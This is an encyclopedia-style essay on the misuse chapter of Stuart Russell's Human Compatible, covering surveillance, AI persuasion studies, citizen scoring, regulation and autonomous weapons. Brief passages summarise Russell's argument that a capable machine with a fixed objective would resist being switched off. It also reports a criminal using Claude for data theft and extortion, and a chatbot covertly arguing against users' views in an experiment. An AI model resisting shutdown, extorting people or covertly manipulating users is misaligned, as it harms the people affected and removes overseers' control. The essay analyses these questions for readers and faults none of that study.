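# Stuart Russell on the misuses of AI: chapter 4 of Human Compatible

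## What the chapter covers and how it was received

"Misuses of AI" is the fourth chapter of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019). The book is about how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Chapter 4 covers the harm people can do with AI that is well short of that level. Its subjects are surveillance and manipulation, weapons that choose their own targets, the loss of paid work, and machines in roles that Russell thinks people should keep.

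Russell was born in Portsmouth, England, in 1962. He studied physics at Oxford, took a doctorate in computer science at Stanford and then joined the University of California, Berkeley, where he is still a professor. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), the field's standard textbook, which is used at more than 1,500 universities. In 2016 he founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. By the time *Human Compatible* appeared, he had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, and in 2017 he helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film about them.

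### Misuse and loss of control

The book as a whole criticises what Russell calls the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. One example is a self-driving car whose passenger asks to reach the airport as fast as possible (p. 140). A car that took the request literally would drive at 180 miles per hour. With "while not exceeding the speed limit" added, it would accelerate and brake as hard as it could, swerving through traffic to stay at the limit. Engineers can keep patching a car, but Russell argues that they cannot count on patching a very capable machine with worldwide reach, because it would have a reason to stop them. Whatever its objective, it could never achieve it after being switched off.

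Reinforcement learning is one way to build machines on this model. The system tries actions and repeats those that earn more reward, much as a baby learns to stand, where being upright is the reward and falling over is the penalty (p. 55). The designer chooses only the reward. The system learns by trial and error how to get it, and may use a method the designer never had in mind.

Loss of control is the harm that follows when a capable machine pursues an objective its makers did not really want. Russell imagines a machine told to cure cancer quickly that gives everyone tumours so it can test drugs on them (p. 138). Misuse is harm that comes from how people choose to use an AI system. When secret police use face recognition on dissidents, the machine works as intended, and a more accurate one would make matters worse.

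Misuse and loss of control overlap more than their definitions suggest. Content-selection algorithms, which decide which posts and videos each user of a platform sees, are an example of both. In chapter 1, Russell treats them as a failure of the standard model. He argues that people with extreme views click more predictably, so an algorithm rewarded for clicks learns to push users towards such views, though nobody asked it to (pp. 8–9). In chapter 4, he lists the same algorithms alongside blackmail and propaganda as means of controlling behaviour (p. 105). Both descriptions can be right. A company that did not foresee such an effect has lost control of its software in a small way, but if it learns of the effect and leaves the objective unchanged, it is misusing the software. Whether the algorithms really had this effect is a separate, empirical question.

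The standard model's flaw also appears when AI is misused. Russell writes that a state that rewards and punishes its citizens by score treats them like reinforcement learning algorithms, and that they will respond by improving their scores instead of their conduct (pp. 106–107).

### The chapter's place in the book

Chapters 1 to 3 explain intelligence in people and machines, chapters 4 to 6 set out the problems, and chapters 7 to 10 propose a solution. Chapter 3 ends with the benefits that human-level AI might bring: a tenfold rise in output per head, a good tutor for every child at almost no cost, and the equivalent of a lawyer, an accountant and a political adviser on call for everyone. Even here, Russell adds the condition that the assistant is "not co-opted by economic and political interests" (p. 101).

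Chapter 3 ends with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase about humanity's "cosmic endowment", and chapter 4 opens by repeating it and turning to "the rapid rate of innovation in the malfeasance sector". Russell warns that people are finding new ways to misuse AI so fast that the chapter will probably be out of date before it is printed, and he asks readers to take it as a call to act. The chapter has six headings and runs from page 103 to page 131 of the Viking edition.

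| Heading | First page | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The automated Stasi | 103 | Surveillance by states and companies |
| Controlling your behavior | 104 | Blackmail, tailored messages, faked video, the scoring of citizens |
| A right to mental security | 107 | Protection from false information |
| Lethal Autonomous Weapons | 110 | Weapons that select and attack people by themselves |
| Eliminating Work as We Know It | 113 | Automation, basic income, work that only people can do |
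| Usurping Other Human Roles | 124 | Humanlike robots, automated decisions about people, biased algorithms |

Russell gives about three pages to weapons, the subject on which he had campaigned hardest, and about eleven to work, although he describes himself as "by no means qualified" to judge what is mainly a matter for economists (p. 113).

Chapter 5 turns to what Russell calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas have no say over their future because a more intelligent species exists, and people could end up in the same position. This argument does not depend on chapter 4, and a reader can reject it and still accept everything in chapter 4. At the end of the pages on weapons, Russell writes that the existential risk from AI "does not come primarily from simple-minded killer robots", though a superintelligent machine in conflict with humanity could certainly use them (p. 113).

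### What the book's main proposal does about misuse

Russell offers designers three principles to replace the standard model (p. 173). The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences; it is initially uncertain what those preferences are; and its evidence about them is what people do. The uncertainty matters most because it gives the machine a reason to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off, since they would do so only if it were getting something wrong.

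This is a remedy for a badly stated objective. An owner with a clear but wicked objective poses a different problem, which Russell addresses in several ways. He argues that a machine that learns from bad people need not become bad, just as criminologists need not become criminals. If it watches an official take bribes to pay university fees, it learns that he wants an education for his children, and it can look for a harmless way to provide one (p. 179).

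Ownership raises a harder problem, which Russell illustrates with a robot, Robbie, who serves only the preferences of his owner, Harriet. If Harriet cares nothing for others, Robbie may steal for her, and if the law makes her liable for the thefts, he will learn only to avoid detection. Even if Robbie obeyed the law, he would find every loophole in it (pp. 215–217). Russell concludes that the machine has to weigh other people's preferences too.

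In Russell's model (pp. 228–229), Alice's utility is *a* + *cb*, where *a* is her own well-being, *b* is Bob's, and *c* measures how much she cares about him. Bob's utility is likewise *b* + *da*. A machine that maximises the sum of their utilities therefore maximises (1 + *d*)*a* + (1 + *c*)*b*. If Alice is selfish, *c* is zero, so Bob's well-being still counts in full and the machine will protect him from her. If she is spiteful, *c* is negative and his well-being counts for less. If *c* is below −1, the machine would try to make him worse off. Russell follows the economist John Harsanyi in proposing to leave malicious preferences out of the sum. But he adds that envy and pride have roughly the same mathematical form as sadism and are much more common (p. 230), so it is not obvious where a designer should stop excluding preferences.

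Russell admits that nobody would buy a machine that serves everybody equally, and allows Robbie some extra loyalty to Harriet (pp. 226–227). The economist Robin Hanson objects, in *Russell's Human Compatible* on the blog Overcoming Bias, that any extra weight brings back the original problem. If Harriet counts double, Robbie has reason to take from a stranger whenever her benefit is more than half the stranger's loss. Hanson would leave the policing to other robots. Where nearly everyone owns one, he expects the robots to watch for cheating and coordinate against it, as people and their employees do now. That is a reasonable reply for neighbours of similar means, but it does little for the citizens of a police state, where the government they need protection from owns most of the robots.

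All of this assumes machines built on the three principles, but the principles don't oblige anyone to build one. Russell concedes this in a short passage in chapter 10, also headed "Misuse" (pp. 253–254). Criminals, terrorists and rogue states would have good reason to get round any rules on design. He worries most that their schemes would fail because they would lose control of badly designed systems to which they had given evil objectives and weapons. He is uneasy about using beneficial superintelligences to hunt down malicious ones, an idea he credits to Bostrom among others, and would rather stop the malicious ones early. He suggests starting with an international campaign against cybercrime and an expansion of the Budapest Convention, the cybercrime treaty.

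This is a thin answer to chapter 4. The surveillance state and the defence ministry in that chapter operate within the law, and the danger is that their schemes will succeed. For those cases Russell relies on treaties, legislation and schooling, which have no particular connection with machines that are uncertain about human preferences.

The last pages of the book discuss what Russell calls enfeeblement, a harm that fits neither category well. He begins with E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), whose characters depend on a machine that they understand less and less. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, because until now knowledge could survive only by passing from one mind to another. Once machines can hold that knowledge and use it to run things, individuals may see little point in years of study, and if everyone reasons that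 way, the species loses its independence. Well-designed machines might decline to take over, but people might overrule them, so Russell thinks the remedy has to be cultural (pp. 254–256). Chapter 4 ends with a related image of a warehouse worker who takes directions from algorithms and is "already partly buried" in the pyramid of machinery that should have raised her up (p. 131).

### Russell's advocacy since 2019

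In 2021 Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series of radio talks, on living with artificial intelligence. Two of the four lectures, on warfare and the economy, took up subjects from chapter 4. The first lecture was about AI as the biggest event in human history, and the last was about a future for humans. Weapons took up three pages of a long book but a quarter of the lecture series. No lecture was devoted to surveillance or the right to mental security.

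Russell testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee in July 2023, alongside the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He asked for a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, and for a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people. Both demands go back to chapter 4, where he describes humanlike robots as a form of dishonesty. He also asked for a compulsory kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. That last demand concerns the book's other subject, loss of control.

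That subject has come to dominate Russell's public statements. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the largest models for at least six months, and a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The pause letter lists propaganda and the automation of jobs among its reasons, but it asks for a pause only on the most powerful systems. In January 2025 he wrote in *Newsweek* that the race to build human-level AI was "a race towards the edge of a cliff". He is one of more than 130,000 people who have since signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it.

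Russell has changed his position on this last point. In 2019 he wrote that he recoiled at the prospect of a ban on general-purpose AI research, and that one would be very hard to enforce because progress happens on whiteboards around the world (pp. 135–136). The new proposal is also a prohibition, but it is conditional and narrower, covering only the building of superintelligence. Russell is also the founding president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

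### The reviews

Some of the warmest praise for chapter 4 came from reviewers who did not accept the rest of the argument. David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed the book for *Nature* and called the discussion of misuses incisive and central to it. He was not persuaded that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive, and he thought Russell's definition of intelligence was inconsistent. For him, the real control problem lies with the "triumphalist creators" of increasingly autonomous technology, a view that makes chapter 4 more important than chapter 5. Book Marks, a site that collects extracts from reviews, reproduces the main passages.

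In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review for *Physics Today*, Dihal (2020) similarly found the treatment of current ethical issues "commendable" and wanted more of it, arguing that too many people write about superintelligence and too few about pressing matters such as algorithmic injustice. Russell does discuss biased algorithms, but only in about three pages near the end of the chapter.

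Both reviewers also thought that Russell neglected the good that AI was already doing. Leslie cited disease detection, disaster relief and work on climate change and biodiversity, and Dihal cited weather forecasts and climate projections. Chapter 3 is only a partial defence against this criticism. Its closing pages describe many benefits, but nearly all of them depend on AI that did not exist in 2019, so readers see present-day AI mainly as a source of harm.

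Jim Hahn, in his Library Journal review of *Human Compatible*, called the misuse chapter a "keystone" and read weapons, surveillance and automation as early signs of a superintelligence that would come into conflict with humankind. On weapons, Russell wrote nearly the opposite (p. 113). Hahn's reading fits social media better, since Russell describes its effects as a foretaste of what more intelligent machines with wrong objectives would do (p. 11).

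Other reviewers focused more on the book as a whole than on this chapter. Ian Sample in the *Guardian* found the book convincing and called it the most important one on AI that year. Scott Alexander began his *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex by saying he valued the book partly "as an artifact", as proof that leading scientists now thought AI safety was worth a book.

Hanson, by contrast, disputed particular sentences of chapter 4 in a post on Overcoming Bias, giving each a line or two as a minor disagreement. He doubts that machines will soon do all routine work, and holds that someone who admits to having no expertise in economics needs a better reason to write about it than the topic's importance. He also suggests that machines that can decide to kill might make fewer mistakes than soldiers, in response to the claim that such machines are a bad idea. Russell mentions that claim only to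 say that governments may not find it persuasive. He bases his case on the weapons being scalable, since an attacker can kill a million times more people by buying a million times more weapons, without needing more operators (p. 112). Hanson does not address that argument. On the right to mental security, he objects that laws against lying have always run into subtle borderline cases and that AI will not make such laws easier to draft. Russell had already granted much of this, writing that no one wants a Ministry of Truth (p. 109).

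## Surveillance and the control of behaviour

Chapter 4 begins with East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, who tapped telephones, read letters and hid cameras in flats and hotels (pp. 103–104). The Stasi needed people to inform on each suspect and to read the reports, and by Russell's account the paperwork was starting to arrive faster than any human organisation could process it. Software that understands speech, text and video removes that limit. A government bent on control could in effect assign each citizen a private Stasi officer who watches them around the clock. Russell adds that companies in fairly free countries already hold far more data on people's purchases, movements, calls and health than the Stasi did.

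To show how many people the old system needed, Russell writes that by some estimates more than a quarter of working-age adults were informants. Historians' counts are far lower. The Bundesarchiv's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS* gives about 189,000 for 1989, or one for every 90 citizens. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs counted 620,000 over the whole life of the state, some of them in West Germany. East Germany had roughly ten million people of working age, so a quarter would have been 2.5 million, while the 1989 figure is about 2 per cent. Russell's endnote cites only Wikipedia (p. 308), and the high figure may go back to a former Stasi colonel's guess of two million, which included occasional informants.

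The mistake does little to weaken Russell's argument. If one adult in four had been an informant, giving everybody a watcher would have taken four times as many. With one informant for every 90 citizens, it would have taken about 90 times as many, so the correct count makes the change Russell fears look bigger. Informants also did things that a camera can't. According to the Bundesarchiv, they infiltrated opposition groups and took an active part in the Stasi's campaigns to break people psychologically. Software can replace people who watch and read more easily than it can replace informants who pose as friends.

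### State surveillance since 2019

The best-documented system is in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the state has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app that sent data from checkpoints, cameras and home visits to a central platform. The platform flagged people for investigation for reasons such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. The system still took a great deal of labour, because officers had to collect much of the data by hand.

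Face recognition has spread further. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia over a man who had carried a cardboard figure of a protester on the Moscow metro. Police had apparently used face recognition to identify and then find him. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that Chinese local authorities bought more face recognition after unrest. In places that had bought more, good weather and other conditions that usually favour protest led to less protest than elsewhere.

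Those systems mostly watch people. Language models could do the reading that overwhelmed the Stasi, but there is less public evidence of their use for this. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned an account, probably linked to a Chinese government body, whose user wanted help with a proposal for checking Uyghurs' travel against police records. The request is good evidence of what officials want, but it does not show that anyone built the tool.

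### Blackmail and tailored messages

Russell describes four ways to use surveillance to change people's behaviour (pp. 104–107). The crudest is automated blackmail, in which a system detects misbehaviour and demands money or obedience. He thinks reinforcement learning would suit it well, since the money gives the system an exact measure of success. His evidence that such blackmail already happens is slight. When he suggested to a security expert in 2015 that it might soon be feasible, the expert laughed and said it was already happening. Russell also cites Delilah, a blackmail bot that became known in 2016.

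A clearer case came in August 2025, when Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, work out how much to demand from each and write the threats. Claude was assisting a person, however, and there is still no well-documented case of a system that learns by itself which threats to make, based on who pays.

The second way is to change what people believe. Propaganda and advertising are old, but Russell says AI can tailor each message to what a person reads and already knows (p. 105). It can also record whether the person opened the message, how long they spent on it and which links they followed, and use this to improve later messages. He says content-selection algorithms on social media have affected political opinion in this way.

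### Do feeds change their users?

Russell claims in chapter 1 that an algorithm rewarded for clicks learns to make its users more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences (pp. 8–9).

Whether an algorithm gets more clicks by doing this depends on how many future posts it takes into account. Suppose a user clicks on 50 per cent of calm posts and 40 per cent of angry ones, but after seeing ten angry posts comes to like them and clicks on 80 per cent from then on. A system that counts only the next click compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows a calm post. It does so every time, so the user's tastes don't change. A system that counts clicks over *n* posts compares 0.5*n* for a calm feed with 4 + 0.8(*n* − 10) for an angry one. The angry feed gets more clicks from *n* = 14 onwards. Over 100 posts it gets 76, compared with 50 for the calm feed.

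Russell acknowledges the point in an endnote (p. 299). He writes that a simple algorithm that has learned from past data to predict clicks may not change users unless the company puts it through A/B tests, in which it tries two versions on different users and keeps the better one. Even if both versions optimise only for the next click, one may happen to turn people into heavier clickers during a month's trial, and the company will then keep that one. Russell also says that reinforcement learning and bandit algorithms, which balance trying new items against repeating successful ones, will change users if they keep track of each user's state or history. This seems too strong for bandits. Like the first system above, a bandit that optimises only for the next click does not choose items for their effect on a user's later clicks, however much data it has on that user.

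Short-sighted systems can still change people by accident. If the user in the example had initially clicked on 60 per cent of angry posts, the first system would have shown only angry posts, and the user's taste would have changed accordingly. Predictability is also not quite the right word for what these systems gain, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but worth nothing. Russell gives no source for the claim that extreme views make people's clicks more predictable.

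Field experiments can test whether feeds change opinions. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in place of the algorithmic one. These users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their attitudes did not measurably change. Companion experiments that cut reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

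Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching a feed algorithm off was the wrong way to test its political effects. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could also measure the effect of switching the algorithm on. People who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the algorithm off had no effect on any of these measures.

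The asymmetry arose because the algorithm promoted conservative posts, and users began to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was removed. This supports Russell's view that a feed can have a lasting effect on its users, but not the rest of his account. The experiment found no change in party loyalty or in hostility to the other party, and it did not test whether people had become easier to predict or whether the software had learned to make them so.

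Deliberately re-ranking a feed can affect hostility, as Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues showed on X in 2025 with a browser extension that moved hostile partisan posts up or down. In January 2024 Russell's Berkeley centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, announced a contest for better ranking algorithms, with $60,000 in prizes, in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024). The organisers then tested five of the algorithms against a control group on 9,386 people, who used an extension that rearranged Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reported that the new rankings reduced polarisation without reducing engagement. If that holds beyond desktop browsers, companies do not have to divide people to keep their attention. The result also makes it harder for a company that leaves a divisive ranking in place to plead ignorance.

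### How well AI persuades

In 2019 Russell could only point to social media feeds as evidence of AI influencing people. Researchers can now use chatbots to test AI persuasion directly, and in short conversations it is strong. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a British policy by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than these debaters did. In a separate test, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. Talking to AI raised the average gift to Save the Children by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

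The reason appears to be volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message, almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had had extra coaching. This is a different advantage from the one Russell described. Other experiments have found that tailoring a message to its reader adds little to one good general message. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

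The result depends on people knowingly taking part in an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without this condition. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of a certain economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary one followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

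This is the best test so far of the unnoticed influence Russell had in mind, and it counts against him. It covers only one policy, and even a single point could matter in a close election if a popular chatbot leaned the same way for everyone. But the authors are probably right that survey experiments overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no sign of the laboratory effects in real politics. Still, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described American campaigns experimenting with AI text conversations, sometimes to persuade voters.

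The third way of controlling behaviour that Russell describes is faking evidence. He expected deepfakes, realistic video or audio of people doing things they never did, to need little more than a written description, and they now do. He also feared "bot armies", millions of false identities that drown out real people (pp. 105–106). The UK's AI Security Institute, in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), lists reports of state-linked groups inventing identities to get hired by Western companies, and of influence operations producing material in many languages. These reports show that such methods are used, but are much weaker evidence that they convince anyone. Easily made fakes also help politicians dismiss genuine recordings, a harm that Russell does not mention.

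### Scoring citizens

The last method is to control behaviour directly, with a government measuring how people behave and rewarding or punishing them for it. Russell gives a fair account of the official reasoning, which is that everyone would be better off if everyone behaved well, and that technology can now measure behaviour, so the state should use it (p. 106). He has three objections.

The first is that constant monitoring makes people miserable beneath an outward show of harmony and takes the merit out of kindness. When someone visits a sick friend to earn points, the friend knows that the visit is no more admirable than stopping at a red light.

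The second is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less accurate once people are under pressure to score highly on it. Russell's example is American college rankings (p. 309). Professors' pay may once have been a fair sign of their quality, so the rankings counted it. Universities then raised pay to climb the rankings, whether or not their professors were any better, and pay no longer indicated much about quality. Russell sees the error of the standard model here again, because the state assumes that its score captures what it really wants.

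His third objection is that a good society needs many kinds of people who contribute in different ways, and a single measure of virtue does not allow for this variety.

The second objection works only against a government that wants its citizens to be good. A government that wants them quiet may be content with the outward obedience that a score produces. The first and third objections still apply to such a government, but they are moral objections, which it can ignore.

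Russell names no country here, though readers will probably think of China's social credit system, set out in a 2014 government plan. That system is less like his scheme than its reputation suggests, because it gives individuals no national score. It is mainly a collection of official records and blacklists, many of them about companies that break rules or fail to pay what they owe. The best-known list of individuals covers people who defy court judgments, usually over debts, and stops them from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. Little of this requires AI. Some local trials came closer to Russell's scheme. The coastal city of Rongcheng gave residents 1,000 points to start, added points for good deeds such as volunteering and deducted them for offences such as traffic violations. Since 2020 the central government has told local authorities that penalties need a basis in law. Xinjiang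 is a better match for the monitoring Russell describes, but the police there relied on fear of detention rather than a score that people could improve.

### The right to mental security

To counter manipulation, Russell proposes adding a right to mental security to the existing right to physical security. He means the right to live in "a largely true information environment" (p. 107). He recognises that this is difficult because Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the freedom to impart information, including false information, through any medium. Democracies have been unwilling to police falsehood, for good reasons, and have trusted that truth will win in the end, which Russell considers naive.

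In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. The models could both raise and lower belief, and those arguing against the conspiracy theory had no consistent advantage. But a later correction reversed the increase in belief, and an instruction to use only accurate information made the models much worse at promoting conspiracies.

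Most of Russell's remedies avoid censorship (pp. 108–110). He would license fact-checkers, as many countries license notaries, so that everyone has some sources they can rely on. He would make lying more expensive, as hotel sites do when they accept reviews only from guests who have paid for a room. He would also punish people who fabricate recordings of real people, by analogy with laws against taping telephone calls without permission. His other remedies rely on incentives. Almost nobody wants to be lied to, so people should adopt tools that detect lies, and news outlets and platforms should sign up to codes of conduct and outside fact-checking.

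The incentives have proved weak. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its outside fact-checking programme in the United States. People who dislike being lied to also still have to notice when it happens. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and listeners' sense of having been lied to. In the conspiracy experiments, people rated the model that misled them as more informative than the one that corrected them. Brief instruction may help a little, and would be cheaper than licensing a profession. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports an experiment suggesting that such instruction makes people harder to sway.

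No country has enacted a right to mental security, but several laws cover parts of it.

| Law | In effect from | Main rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's bot disclosure law | July 2019 | Nobody may use a bot that hides what it is to sell something or influence a vote |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, and manipulative AI that causes significant harm |
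| US Take It Down Act | May 2025; platforms' duties from May 2026 | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request |
| China's labelling rules | September 2025 | AI-generated content must carry labels |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 for most systems | People must learn that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes must carry a label |

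None of these goes as far as the penalty Russell proposes for making fictitious recordings of real people, because they only require a label or forbid a particular harm. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes as a violation of free speech, the obstacle Russell had foreseen. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, his one example of action by a democracy, has largely given way to the EU's Digital Services Act. It was also narrower than he suggests, since it covered only content that was already criminal, not false news in general.

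The EU's AI Act goes further than Russell asked by banning social scoring by companies as well as governments. But the Act does not apply to systems used solely for national security, so it leaves out the agencies most like the Stasi. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. The X experiment suggests that this option comes too late for many people, because they will still be following the accounts that the algorithm led them to.

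## Autonomous weapons and the film Slaughterbots

Russell begins his pages on weapons by complaining that press articles on lethal autonomous weapons usually carry pictures from the *Terminator* films, so readers suppose that the danger is conscious, humanlike machines taking over the world (pp. 110–111). Even the German government had officially stated that an autonomous weapon must be self-aware, which Russell compares to saying that a missile has to fly faster than light. In his view such a weapon needs no more autonomy than a chess program, which is given the goal of winning and decides where to move and which enemy pieces to take.

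By that standard, autonomous weapons already existed. Russell's example is the Harop, an Israeli aircraft with a ten-foot wingspan that circles an area for up to six hours and destroys anything that fits a description, such as a tank or an air-defence radar. The older Harpy would have been a clearer example because it homes in on radar signals by itself, whereas the manufacturer sells the Harop with an operator who can pick the target and call off the attack. Russell expected small weapons for killing individual people to follow "in fairly short order", since the drones, cameras and software for tracking people already existed.

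### The scalability argument

Russell's main objection to autonomous weapons is that they are scalable, meaning that the same few people can launch a hundred or 100,000 of them. Mass killing has so far needed many killers. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that about 200,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Remotely piloted drones still require many people, because the number of pilots needed grows with the number of drones. If each pilot flies one drone, an attack with 100,000 drones takes 100,000 pilots, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan.

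Russell adds that such weapons would suit an attacker better than nuclear bombs or carpet bombing (pp. 112–113). They leave property intact and can target only the people who might resist an occupation, or visibly identifiable members of an ethnic group or religion. They also lack the clear threshold that has helped prevent nuclear war since 1945. Any use of a nuclear weapon would unmistakably cross that threshold, but drone attacks could grow from a hundred deaths to a thousand and then to 100,000 without any one step standing out.

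More accurate weapons do not answer this argument, because an attacker who wants to kill civilians can use them too. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell accepted that better technology should mean fewer civilians hit by mistake, which some people consider a reason to build it. Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, added that using large numbers of drones magnifies mistakes. If each of 10,000 drones has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target, about 100 will do so. If the drones share information, one drone's mistake can spread to all 10,000.

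### The UN definition and the Swiss test

Russell writes that the United Nations defines autonomous weapons as systems that "locate, select, and eliminate human targets without human intervention" (p. 110), but the UN had no agreed definition in 2019, when the book was published. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had described governments at the UN talks holding incompatible ideas of autonomy (CNAS, 2015). Some thought that existing systems qualified, while Britain thought that autonomous weapons might never exist. The nearest UN wording is probably in a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, but he wrote of "targets" in general. Limiting the definition to human targets also doesn't fit Russell's own example, the Harop, because the targets he lists for it are radars and tanks. By 2021 Russell was speaking more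 cautiously of "the beginnings of an agreed upon definition".

Russell also says he has been told that the Swiss defence department built and tested "a real Slaughterbot" and found it feasible and lethal (p. 111). The test Switzerland made public was narrower. In April 2018, a government drone centre tested a small explosive charge on a model of a human head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive. This supports the claim that the weapon would be lethal, but doesn't show whether a drone could find a particular person and fly to them.

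### The making of the film

Two years before the film, on 28 July 2015, Russell and other researchers argued in an open letter that an arms race in military AI "should be prevented by a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". One of the letter's organisers wrote in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* that more than 2,700 AI and robotics researchers soon signed it. In August 2017 the heads of more than 100 robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk, sent a similar appeal to the UN.

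Russell felt that the message was not getting through. In an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he told Crowder (2017) about meeting a very senior US defence official, who cited his own experts in assuring Russell that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films. Russell decided that a film would explain the real worry better, and wrote a one-page outline. The British company Space Digital developed the script, which kept little of the outline, and came up with the opening scene. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, paid for the production.

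*Slaughterbots* came out on 12 November 2017 and lasts just under eight minutes. In it, the head of an arms company demonstrates a palm-sized drone by having it attack a mannequin. He tells the audience that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder members of Congress and student activists. At the end, Russell appears as himself and says that the film combines technologies that already exist. All the drones in the film are computer-generated. Campaigners showed the film that November in Geneva, where governments were discussing autonomous weapons, and it had more than two million views within weeks.

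Russell continued to campaign against autonomous weapons after *Human Compatible*, including in his Reith Lecture on warfare. In late 2021 the Future of Life Institute released a sequel to *Slaughterbots* about further attacks on civilians. The institute promoted it with a call for a legally binding treaty and a panel discussion in which Russell took part (Future of Life Institute, 2021).

### The dispute with Paul Scharre

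The most substantial criticism of the film came from Paul Scharre of CNAS, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film effective propaganda and a failure as an argument for a ban. He did not dispute the basic technology. He objected to four assumptions about how people would use it, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reproduces:

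- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- no effective defence against them exists;
- governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre also doubted that a ban would help. Terrorists could still build crude weapons from hobby drones, and a ban might not cover the weapons in the film, because they attack selectively.

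In January 2018 Russell replied with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, all of the Future of Life Institute. They maintained that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They also argued that Scharre's doubts about a ban contradicted the historical record, and that it was wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

Russell had given his version of the historical argument to Crowder. Anyone can look up how to make a chemical weapon, he said, yet nobody mass-produces them, because the Chemical Weapons Convention keeps large quantities off the market and requires companies to check their customers. He conceded that autonomous weapons would become easier for small groups to make. But he said an attacker would need autonomy only with tens of thousands of drones, because people could pilot a few dozen themselves.

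That is a good answer to the objection about terrorists with hobby drones, but the comparison with chemical weapons is weaker than it looks. Inspectors can measure a stockpile of chemicals, but a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be the same machine with different software, so an army could keep a legal stock of piloted drones and convert them in a crisis.

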